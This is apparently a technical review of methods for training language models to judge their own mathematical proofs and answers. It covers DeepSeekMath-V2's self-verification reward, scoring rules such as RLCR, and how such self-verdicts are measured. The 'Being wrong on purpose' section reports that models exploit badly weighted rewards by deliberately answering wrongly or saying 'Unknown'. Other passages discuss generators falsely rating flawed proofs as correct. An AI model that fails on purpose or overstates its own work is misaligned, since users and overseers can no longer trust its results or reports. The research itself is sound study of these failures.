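√((1 − ρ) / ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ / (1 − ρ)) for the lower one

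If only one of eight responses admits failure, it gets +2.65. If seven admit failure, the one false claim gets −2.65. However small the bonus is, training on unsolved problems therefore strongly reinforces admissions when they are rare and, once they are common, suppresses the remaining false claims just as strongly.

By the same arithmetic, training could reinforce giving up. Suppose seven serious attempts fail and their analyses get ms = 0.5, so each response earns 0.12. An eighth response, with a deliberately broken proof and a perfect analysis, earns 0.24 and gets an advantage of +2.65.

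All of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the average, the advantages shrink in proportion to the weight. DeepSeekMath-V2 may have used either version, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier reasoning model from the same company, includes the division and *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves it out.

The division has affected results in experiments. He et al. trained models to answer only if they could reach the accuracy the user specified in the prompt. A higher target meant a larger penalty for wrong answers. When they reproduced an earlier method that used the division, the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the target. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty rarely affected the advantages.

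Their method leaves out the division. Trained this way, the 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the difference between targets almost vanished. They also had to start with large penalties and reduce them during training, because small penalties throughout gave nearly the same behaviour for every target. DeepSeek's reward can take more values than theirs, so its weights probably matter in more groups.

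Dividing by the standard deviation can also make stated probabilities too extreme. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a simple model to predict random yes-or-no outcomes from 20 categories, each with its own true probability, using a reward that favours stating that probability. With the division, the model learned to state the lowest allowed probability, 1%, whenever the truth was below 50%, and the highest, 99%, whenever it was above. Absolute distance encourages the same all-or-nothing behaviour. Without the division, the model's stated probabilities were accurate. They found the same effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene experiments. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

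They trace the problem to how the division rescales rewards. Once most of a model's predictions are high, the rewards vary more when the outcome is "no" than when it is "yes". Dividing by the larger variation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so the predictions become more extreme, which strengthens the effect. In their experiments, however, all responses in a group predicted the same random outcome. In proof training, each response has its own proof, which may be right or wrong, so the bias may not carry over in the same form.

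### Paying for a stated probability

DeepSeek could ask the generator how likely its proof is to be correct, and reward it for an accurate number. Statisticians have studied such rewards for decades under the name of scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If q is the stated probability, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is

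(q − c)²

Lower scores are better, so a developer subtracts the score from the reward. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Understating or overstating the probability therefore always lowers the expected reward.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. It combines a reward for correctness with a penalty equal to the Brier score:

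R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where the reward averages p². Because p² rises with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.55, reporting 55% confidence earns 0.30 on average, compared with only 0.10 for reporting 100%.

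The rewards call for quite different statements from a model with the same belief. In this comparison, the answer or proof is either right or wrong, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives every analysis full marks:

| Chance of being right | DeepSeekMath-V2 | FABSVer | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | wrong | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0 | correct | 0.40 |
| 55% | 1 | correct | 0.55 |
| 99% | 1 | correct | 0.99 |

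He and colleagues prove a relationship that helps explain the difference. In their setup, a model decides whether to answer at every threshold t between 0 and 1, and it answers whenever its stated confidence meets the threshold. A correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Adding up the scores over all thresholds and doubling the total gives exactly the RLCR reward. When proofs are graded as right or wrong, DeepSeek's reward tests the model only at the 50% threshold, so it can't encourage finer distinctions.

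DeepSeek could get part of the benefit while keeping its three verdicts by squaring the distance between s′ and s. For a proof that is either right or fatally wrong, the penalty would then always be 0.25 for a verdict of 0.5 and would average 1 − p for a verdict of 1. The model would score best by claiming success only when it was more than 75% sure the proof was right, and by giving the middle verdict when it was between 25% and 75% sure. This again ignores the meta-verifier, which would penalise the model for giving a middle verdict without naming a real defect.

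### How RLCR worked in practice

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two kinds of question. The first kind came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The second kind was mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers:

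| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, for answers with similar confidence. A model could bring it to zero without judging individual answers, by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The last column rules this out for RLCR. It gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no discrimination. By this measure, models trained only for correctness could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones, while models trained with RLCR were moderately good at it and lost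 almost no accuracy.

The RLCR model could probably have done better. A separate model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the mathematics solutions scored 0.78, well above RLCR's 0.67. The solutions evidently contained signs of error that the RLCR model did not use when stating its confidence.

The experiment also separated the effect of the reward from that of the prompt, which Shao and colleagues did not do for proofs. On HotpotQA, the reward reduced calibration error far more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

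The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness. That is still a large error, and the RLCR model sometimes assigned high confidence to two contradictory answers.

### Being wrong on purpose

A proper scoring rule makes honest confidence pay, but it doesn't ensure that trying to be right pays. This depends on how much weight confidence has. If RLCR multiplied the Brier penalty by k, a model that reported its confidence honestly would earn

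p − k · p(1 − p)

With k = 2, the expected reward for honest effort is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model could then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. With k = 1, the expected reward for honest effort is p², so honest effort is never worse than failing on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in this sense, and show that models do exploit the unsafe ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random, which makes some questions much harder. Its accuracy depended on the weight of the Brier penalty:

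| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |

With the heavier penalty, the model lost accuracy mostly on harder questions, where it had the least to gain from an honest attempt. It answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. The same penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. It had hardly any effect on an easier set, even on the hard questions, so a model with an incentive to fail on purpose does not always do so.

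Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is risky because its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. When Damani and colleagues tested it on a toy task of predicting random draws, the model chose an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log-score model still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, but those questions included both key paragraphs, so the model had the least incentive to give up. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on their modified questions, to 20% even on the easy ones.

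By this standard, DeepSeek's reward is safe if every analysis gets ms = 1 and every proof is either right or wrong. The best expected reward is the larger of p and 0.24 + 0.52p, and both rise with p. The meta-verifier can break this guarantee, because it may score the analysis of a deliberately broken proof higher than the analysis of a serious attempt that failed. RLCR avoids this particular problem by scoring a number and ignoring the written analysis, but it doesn't directly reward the model for naming a real gap.

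Several groups have since built on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and takes into account the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. He et al. compared RLCR with their own method, which has the model decide directly whether to answer at a given accuracy target. At 4 billion parameters, their model fell short of the target by 1.3 percentage points on average, against 9.0 for RLCR, but RLCR scored higher overall once they counted the value of answering. At 30 billion parameters, their model did better on both measures. Their RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, although its prompt didn't require this.

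These methods all rely on answers that are either right or wrong, but DeepSeek's verifier can also give a proof 0.5. With a squared penalty, the model does best by reporting its expected score, which is 0.5 both for a proof that certainly has a minor gap and for one that is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. To distinguish these cases, the model would have to state a separate probability for each score. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

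## Do DeepSeekMath-V2's results show that it can judge its own proofs?

The results show this only in part. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes better proofs when it checks and revises its own work, and experts confirmed most of the proofs that scored highest across its many separate checks. But Shao and colleagues compare the model's scores for its own proofs only with scores from their own verifier, so it is unclear how often it gives its own flawed proofs the top score of 1.

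### Stopping and choosing by self-verdict

The most direct test used the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the proposals from which the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes its problems. Hard problems often need more than the 128,000 tokens that the model can use in one response, so Shao and colleagues let it work in several attempts:

1. The model writes a proof, a self-analysis and a self-verdict.
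2. If the self-verdict is below 1, the model gets its previous output back and tries to fix the issues it named.
3. The thread ends when the model gives itself a 1, or after eight attempts (the first one and up to seven refinements).

DeepSeekMath-V2 ran 32 independent threads for each problem. The final verifier then analysed each thread's last proof 32 times, and a majority vote of those analyses decided the proof's score.

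DeepSeekMath-V2's average score rose substantially with more attempts. The proofs that the model rated highest for each problem scored well above the thread average. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper concludes that the generator "can reliably differentiate between high-quality and flawed proofs".

The second result is evidence that the model can tell its better proofs from its worse ones, at least by the verifier's standard. If the self-verdicts were unrelated to the verifier's scores, the proofs chosen by self-verdict would score about the same as the average. It is harder to tell how good the choices were. Shao and colleagues don't report the verifier's score for the best of the 32 proofs, so the model may often have passed over a better one. They also don't explain how they broke ties for the highest self-verdict, which will be common because a self-verdict has only three possible values.

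The gain from extra attempts is weaker evidence, because they also give the model more tokens to reason with, up to about a million over eight attempts of 128,000 each. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, compared several ways of spending extra tokens on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In their own method, the model summarises its attempt without judging it, discards the rest and tries again from the summary. This improved accuracy more than having the model verify or refine its own answers. Shao and colleagues do not report a test that gives DeepSeekMath-V2 the same number of tokens without the self-analysis, which would be needed to isolate the effect of self-judgement.

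### Agreement with the verifier is not correctness

The generator started as a copy of DeepSeek's verifier, so both may overlook the same flaws, and a Shortlist proof that both rate highly may still be wrong.

Suppose that all 32 proofs of a problem are fatally flawed, but four have a gap that both the generator and the verifier overlook, so both rate those four 1. The thread average is 4/32, or 0.125, while the chosen proof scores 1. Choosing by self-verdict looks extremely effective, although none of the proofs is correct.

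DeepSeek's verifier is surely better than this, but a close relative of it was lenient. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, Google DeepMind's set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Speciale gave the proofs an average of 73.8% over 64 gradings each, compared with 61.9% from human experts.

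Yang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a proof got 0 if any of its 64 gradings was 0. The total fell to 57.7%, slightly below the human figure. So many of the overrated proofs had a fatal flaw that was caught in at least one grading but hidden by averaging. The majority vote that Shao and colleagues used on the Shortlist would also hide a flaw caught in only a minority of the analyses.

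Shao and colleagues do not report how often the model's claims about its proofs were false when checked against human grades, before or after training. They also report no results for weights other than 0.76 and 0.24. Without a training run that leaves out the self-analysis reward, we could not credit that reward even if the model judged its own proofs accurately.

### What false claims cost

The rate of false claims matters a great deal when a model writes many proofs and a program uses its self-verdicts to choose among them. Suppose that the model writes 1,000 proofs of hard problems, of which 100 are correct, and that it gives a 1 to 90 of the correct ones. The table compares two rates of false claims, meaning the share of flawed proofs that the model rates 1:

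| | 10% false claims | 2% false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proofs rated 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Flawed proofs rated 1 | 90 | 18 |
| Chance that a self-verdict of 1 is right | 50% | 83% |
| Chance of a false claim among 32 attempts when all are flawed | 97% | 48% |

A model that recognises 90% of its flawed proofs can still be wrong in half of its claims of success. On a problem it can't solve, it will almost always claim to have proved the result at least once in 32 independent attempts. Even if it missed only 2% of its flawed proofs, this would happen about half the time.

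Refinement makes the problem worse, because a thread continues until the model gives itself a 1 or runs out of attempts. With 32 threads of up to eight attempts each, the model has up to 256 chances to make a false claim. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in 256 attempts would be over 99%. The real figure could be lower, because attempts at the same problem tend to share mistakes.

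A self-verdict of 1 is less reliable on harder problems, because fewer of the proofs are correct. If only 1% are correct, a self-verdict of 1 is right 31% of the time, even at the lower rate of false claims. Shao and colleagues consider self-verification especially important for open problems, where correct proofs are likely to be rarest.

### The high-compute search

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results come from a different procedure, which relies on many separate analyses of each proof:

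1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each one 64 times.
2. The program selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that found issues.
3. The model writes a refined proof from each of the 512 pairs, and the new proofs join the pool.
4. The search repeats the second and third steps for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

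A single problem can therefore take more than 8,000 refined proofs and, if each one gets 64 analyses, over half a million analyses. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

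The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant that year scored 90.

These are the strongest results in the paper, because people graded the proofs. They show that the model's analyses can guide a search to correct proofs of very hard problems. But they don't test self-verdicts, because the scores in the search come from separate runs in which the model reads a finished proof as a verifier would, a skill it learned mainly through the verifier's training. A model could check proofs very well in separate runs and still overrate its own proofs as it writes them, which is the fault the self-analysis reward was meant to fix.

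Shao and colleagues also report that on problems the model did not fully solve, it typically identified the genuine issues in its proofs, while its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. This is their only expert-checked evidence that the model recognises its failures. It is encouraging, but they don't say in how many proofs the model identified the issues. The three contests contain just four problems that the model did not fully solve, although IMO-ProofBench has more. They also don't say whether any flawed proof passed all 64 analyses, which is what a user would most want to know about a proof that passed.

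### How much are 64 checks worth?

Passing 64 analyses is a demanding standard, but a search can produce so many proofs that some flawed ones get through. Suppose that each analysis has an independent 5% chance of spotting a subtle flaw. A proof with that flaw then passes all 64 with probability

0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04

If all 512 new proofs in a round had such a flaw, about 19 of them would pass.

A model that overlooks a flaw once will often overlook it again, so real analyses are not independent. *AdvancedMathBench* tested its verifier on 94 proofs kept out of training. A single pass accepted 23% of the invalid proofs. The test was then repeated with eight passes, and a proof was accepted only if all eight accepted it. If the passes had been independent and every flaw equally hard to spot, about one invalid proof in 130,000 would have been accepted, but 15% were. DeepSeek's 64 analyses probably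 have the same weakness, although its verifier may overlook fewer flaws on each pass.

No independent group appears to have published expert grades of DeepSeekMath-V2's verdicts on its own proofs. The nearest evidence is for a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged proofs by various models. On a benchmark of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each with an expert's judgement, it accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones. It rejected only 55.8% of the invalid proofs for adequate reasons.

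At those rates, if 10% of a model's proofs were correct, a proof that DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted would be correct only 23% of the time. The figure would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the benchmark's developers chose proofs on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed. Still, when most proofs are wrong, a single acceptance by a strong model is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

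OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also a stronger prover than checker on the benchmark. Its own proofs had relatively few reasoning errors and almost no structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. As a verifier, however, it accepted 112 invalid proofs, nearly 90% of which had reasoning or structural errors.

### Do later proof models need the reward?

Several strong proof-writing models have appeared since DeepSeekMath-V2. The reports on three of them describe no reward for matching the model's verdict on its own proof to a verifier's score. But all three models have links to DeepSeekMath-V2, so they don't clearly show that the reward is unnecessary.

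NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate 410,000 proofs and 400,000 verifications generated by Speciale. None of the reinforcement-learning stages they describe trains it on proofs. For contests, they reused DeepSeek's procedure of generating, verifying and refining proofs, starting with 128 proofs and running up to eight rounds.

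The model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, again solving five problems. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, its score rose from 40.7% after the first round to 53.4% after the fifth, with Speciale grading under the stricter rule. A model can therefore learn to check and improve its own proofs by imitation alone. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that DeepSeek trained Speciale with the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward, so the NVIDIA model may have inherited some of what Speciale learned from that reward.

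The olympiad score also has a weak point in the grading of the second problem. A former IMO gold medallist graded the other solutions, but the model's solution to this one was a long calculation that was hard for a person to check, so Yang and colleagues used a language model to grade it. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *QED-Nano* that such a grader can be wrong on this kind of proof. It scored their own model's calculation for the same problem much higher than their human evaluator did. The evaluator had found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

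QED-Nano has only 4 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues first trained it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's solutions, then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a separate model graded each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for the problem, and the reward did not cover self-assessment. On IMO-ProofBench, imitation raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 40.0%. On another set of proof problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 33.3% to 44.9%.

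Qu and colleagues then tried several ways of giving the model more computation on IMO-ProofBench:

| Procedure | Score | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One response | 40.0% | 94,000 |
| Summarise and retry | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| DeepSeek's procedure | 54.0% | 1.6 million |
| Combining earlier solutions | 56.9% | 2.0 million |

DeepSeek's repeated self-evaluation worked well for a model that had never been rewarded for judging its own proofs. But the last procedure did slightly better with somewhat more computation. In that procedure, the model writes new solutions from random groups of earlier ones, and a model judges solutions only at the end, in a knockout tournament. Self-evaluation is thus a useful way to improve proofs with extra computation, but not the only one.

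On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek's procedure lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure's prompts require rigorous proofs, so the model rejected correct solutions that skipped details and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. The same procedure raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is unrelated to DeepSeekMath-V2, from 61.5% to 69.8%. Evidently, a model can benefit from checking its own work without being trained with DeepSeek's reward.

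DeepSeek's own next model is the hardest to classify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company jointly trained one network to produce and grade answers on tasks that are hard to verify. This could improve the model's judgement of its own proofs, but the report does not mention a reward for judging its own work accurately. DeepSeek may have kept the earlier reward without describing it, since the training adapts DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline.

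Like Nemotron 3 Ultra, these models suggest that a model can become a strong prover without the self-analysis reward in its own training. The reward could still make models more honest, but none of these reports measures how often the models make false claims, so they can't show whether leaving out the reward makes them less honest.

For its most demanding test, DeepSeek replaced the model's final judgement with a formal check in Lean. The model wrote proofs in prose and filtered them by self-verification, and the surviving proofs guided an agent that wrote formal proofs in Lean. This system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam. If the model wrongly approves a prose proof, it may mislead the agent and waste computation, but Lean will not accept a formal proof with a gap.

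## What do experiments with checkable answers show?

Experts have to read a model's proofs one by one to measure how often it wrongly approves them. When problems have a known final answer, a short program can check the model's self-verdicts instead. It compares the model's answer with the answer key, then checks whether the self-verdict matches the result. Since the standard is the answer key, not another model's verdict, a model doesn't score higher by missing the same errors as a verifier.

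Experiments with checkable answers show that models can learn to recognise some of their own wrong answers. The gains are smaller than the published accuracies suggest, because a model that gets most problems wrong can achieve high accuracy in judging its answers by calling them all wrong.

### What an answer key misses

As in the stamp example, a solution with flawed reasoning can still match the answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in the solutions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Those 24, about 16% of the solutions with right answers,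 would have passed a check against an answer key.

Most of these errors did little damage, since only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. But Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it was unjustified. A proof grader would mark down such a claim, so the physics figures probably understate how common these flaws are in proofs.

A model can also judge an answer without following the argument. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a test of three language models as judges of 720 mathematics solutions with planted errors. Errors in the reasoning that left the final answer unchanged barely affected how often the judges accepted a solution. When only the final number was wrong, acceptance fell to 18% for one judge, 34% for another and 71% for the third. When the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning,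 the first two judges accepted more solutions, 25% and 54%, even though more of each solution was wrong. A model could therefore become good at judging answers and still overlook gaps in proofs.

### Two ways to train self-verdicts

In the RISE method from *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A program scores each solution 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for an answer outside the required box. The model then receives some of its solutions in a new prompt with these scoring rules, writes a short critique and predicts the program's score. Only an exact match counts as right. Both tasks train the same model through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with a second network's forecast. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward.

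Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 competition problems from a collection called MATH, and trained copies on solving alone for comparison. FABSVer, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses the same base models and problem collection, but trains with GRPO. Writing the solution and the self-verdict in one response helped reduce the training time to between 51% and 71% of RISE's. These are the averages over five sets of test problems:

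| Model size | Training | Problems solved | Self-verdicts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | Solving only | 24.0% | 26.8% |
| 1.5 billion | RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% |
| 1.5 billion | FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% |
| 3 billion | Solving only | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| 3 billion | RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% |
| 3 billion | FABSVer | 33.9% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | Solving only | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% |
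| 7 billion | FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% |

On these figures, rewarding self-verdicts nearly triples the smallest model's accuracy at judging itself and costs nothing in problems solved.

The model also learns to judge its own solutions more accurately when it practises on its current ones. In one variant of RISE, Liu and colleagues replaced these with a fixed set collected earlier from a model trained only on solving. The resulting model solved about as many problems as under standard RISE, but its verdicts on its own solutions were clearly less accurate. This makes sense, because a model's mistakes change as it learns.

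### From calling everything correct to spotting errors

FABSVer gives the highest expected reward for calling an answer correct whenever the answer has more than a one-third chance of being right. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all, that chance is the share of problems it solves. So once it solves more than a third of its training problems, it does best by calling every answer correct.

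Pan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in their models. Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct, so the accuracy of their self-verdicts rose with the share of answers they got right. If every verdict is "correct", the two are equal. They call this free-riding. Later, when the answers were improving more slowly, the accuracy of the self-verdicts rose above that of the answers. They call this second phase forced learning, because the model could now gain much more reward only by identifying its errors.

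However, the incentive to identify errors existed from the start, and it was larger then. The model receives 0.25 instead of nothing for each wrong answer it recognises, so a model that solves 40% of its problems and labels every answer correct could add 0.15 to its average reward by judging perfectly. At 60%, it could add only 0.10. The late start therefore probably reflects what was easier to learn, not a change in what was rewarded.

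Pan and colleagues also found that verdict accuracy exceeded solving accuracy by less in larger models. They suggest that larger models already have some skill at checking and need less training in it. But larger models also solve more problems, which limits how large the gap can be. If a model solves 77% of the problems, its verdict accuracy can be at most 23 points higher.

### Comparing the models with a constant verdict

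The simplest test of a self-verdict is whether it beats a verdict that never changes. A model that always says "incorrect" is right whenever it fails, so on very hard problems it is nearly always right. The next table compares FABSVer's self-verdicts with the better of the two constant verdicts on each set of problems:

| Problems | 1.5B: solved | Best constant | Self-verdicts | 7B: solved | Best constant | Self-verdicts |
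| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 56.8% | 56.8% | 81.0% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.6% | 69.4% | 83.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 76.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 41.0% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 91.7% | 13.8% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Minerva | 18.7% | 81.3% | 61.4% | 35.4% | 64.6% | 47.5% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correctly 91.7% of the time on AIME, a hard American school competition. This is the most impressive figure here but one of the least informative, because nearly all the answers were wrong. The model attempted each of 30 problems eight times, and only 11 of its 240 answers were right. Its verdicts were right 220 times, while always saying "incorrect" would have been right 229 times.

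The 7-billion-parameter model beats the constant verdict by 11 points on MATH and by 24 points on AMC, an easier competition than AIME. On Minerva, both models do much worse than a constant verdict, and the larger one is right less than half the time. The 3-billion-parameter model also beats the constant verdict on the first three sets and does worse than it on AIME and Minerva.

This comparison is strict because the constant verdict is "correct" for one set and "incorrect" for another, and which one suits new problems isn't known in advance. Saying "incorrect" everywhere would give 73.4% for the smallest model and 55.9% for the largest, and FABSVer does better than both.

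RISE's smallest model does not pass even this easier test. It solves 24.4% of the problems, so always predicting a wrong answer would be right up to 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model's 74.5%. (The exact figure depends on how many answers were outside the box.) The copy trained only on solving got 24.0% of its answers and 26.8% of its self-verdicts right, which is about what it would get by judging almost every answer correct. Much of the jump from 26.8% to 74.5% could therefore come from switching from nearly always judging answers correct to usually judging them wrong. That switch can't explain the whole jump, because on MATH the same RISE model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged its own answers accurately 75.9% of the time.

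Base rates also explain why FABSVer's average verdict accuracy falls from 79.8% to 73.7% as the models get larger. Larger models solve more problems, which lowers the accuracy of the best constant verdicts from 76.1% to 68.1%. FABSVer's margin over those verdicts grows from 3.7 to 5.7 points.

Pan and colleagues loosely define their measure as agreement between the self-verdict and the known answer, and report it as plain accuracy. They acknowledge that a single metric cannot fully capture how well a model verifies. They took RISE's figures from Liu and colleagues, whose models had to choose among three scores in a separate prompt, so the comparison between the two methods is approximate.

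### Measures that a constant verdict cannot win

Plain accuracy mixes two rates that matter separately. One is the share of right answers that the model accepts, called sensitivity. The other is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, called specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy in judging correct answers and its accuracy in judging incorrect ones. A model that always gives the same verdict gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however hard the problems are.

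Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between automated judges. In one example, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. The first judge catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second catches 47 and raises 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score 92%. The first judge has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and one that never reported a violation would score 50%.

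The published FABSVer figures limit balanced accuracy but don't determine it. On AIME, the smallest model's balanced accuracy could be anywhere between 96%, if it accepted all 11 of its right answers and rejected 209 of its 229 wrong ones, and 48%, if it rejected all 11 right answers. So a model that scores below the constant verdict may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

For the largest model on MATH, the same calculation gives between 74% and 92%, and even the lower figure is well above chance. At that lower figure, however, the model would have accepted all its right answers and also 52% of its wrong ones, which is compatible with its self-verdict accuracy of 88.3%.

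When a model states a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Suppose a user accepts every answer whose stated confidence is above some cutoff. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cutoff is lowered. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Damani and colleagues used this measure of discrimination for RLCR. If there are only two possible verdicts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

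AUROC depends only on how a model's stated confidences rank its answers. A model that gives 90% confidence to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because a model's stated confidence may rank its answers well even when it is on the wrong scale.

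### Judging the problem instead of the solution

A model can have a high AUROC even if its scores don't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Over all twenty answers, the AUROC is 0.9 and balanced accuracy is 90%. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten answers have the same score. A model could produce these scores by recognising which question is hard, without reading its solutions.

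Some methods use a model's certainty in choosing its tokens instead of a self-verdict, and Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in this signal. In all five models they tested, on AIME problems and hard science questions, certainty was better for identifying questions the model tends to get right than for telling which of its answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

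Task difficulty alone can predict a model's success well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, recorded how often each of four models had succeeded at past tasks. On AppWorld, where a model carries out errands in simulated apps, they used the record on similar tasks to forecast success before the model began, so the forecast couldn't include information about what went wrong in the attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the forecast had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the confidence the model stated after finishing. For Qwen3.5 the figures were 0.83 and 0.58, and for two Gemini models the two were about equal.

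The models had some of that information. With difficulty held constant, their stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine sets of tasks. This kind of discrimination matters when a model reports that its proof is flawed, since a model can also label a proof "incorrect" because it usually fails at olympiad problems, without having found a gap.

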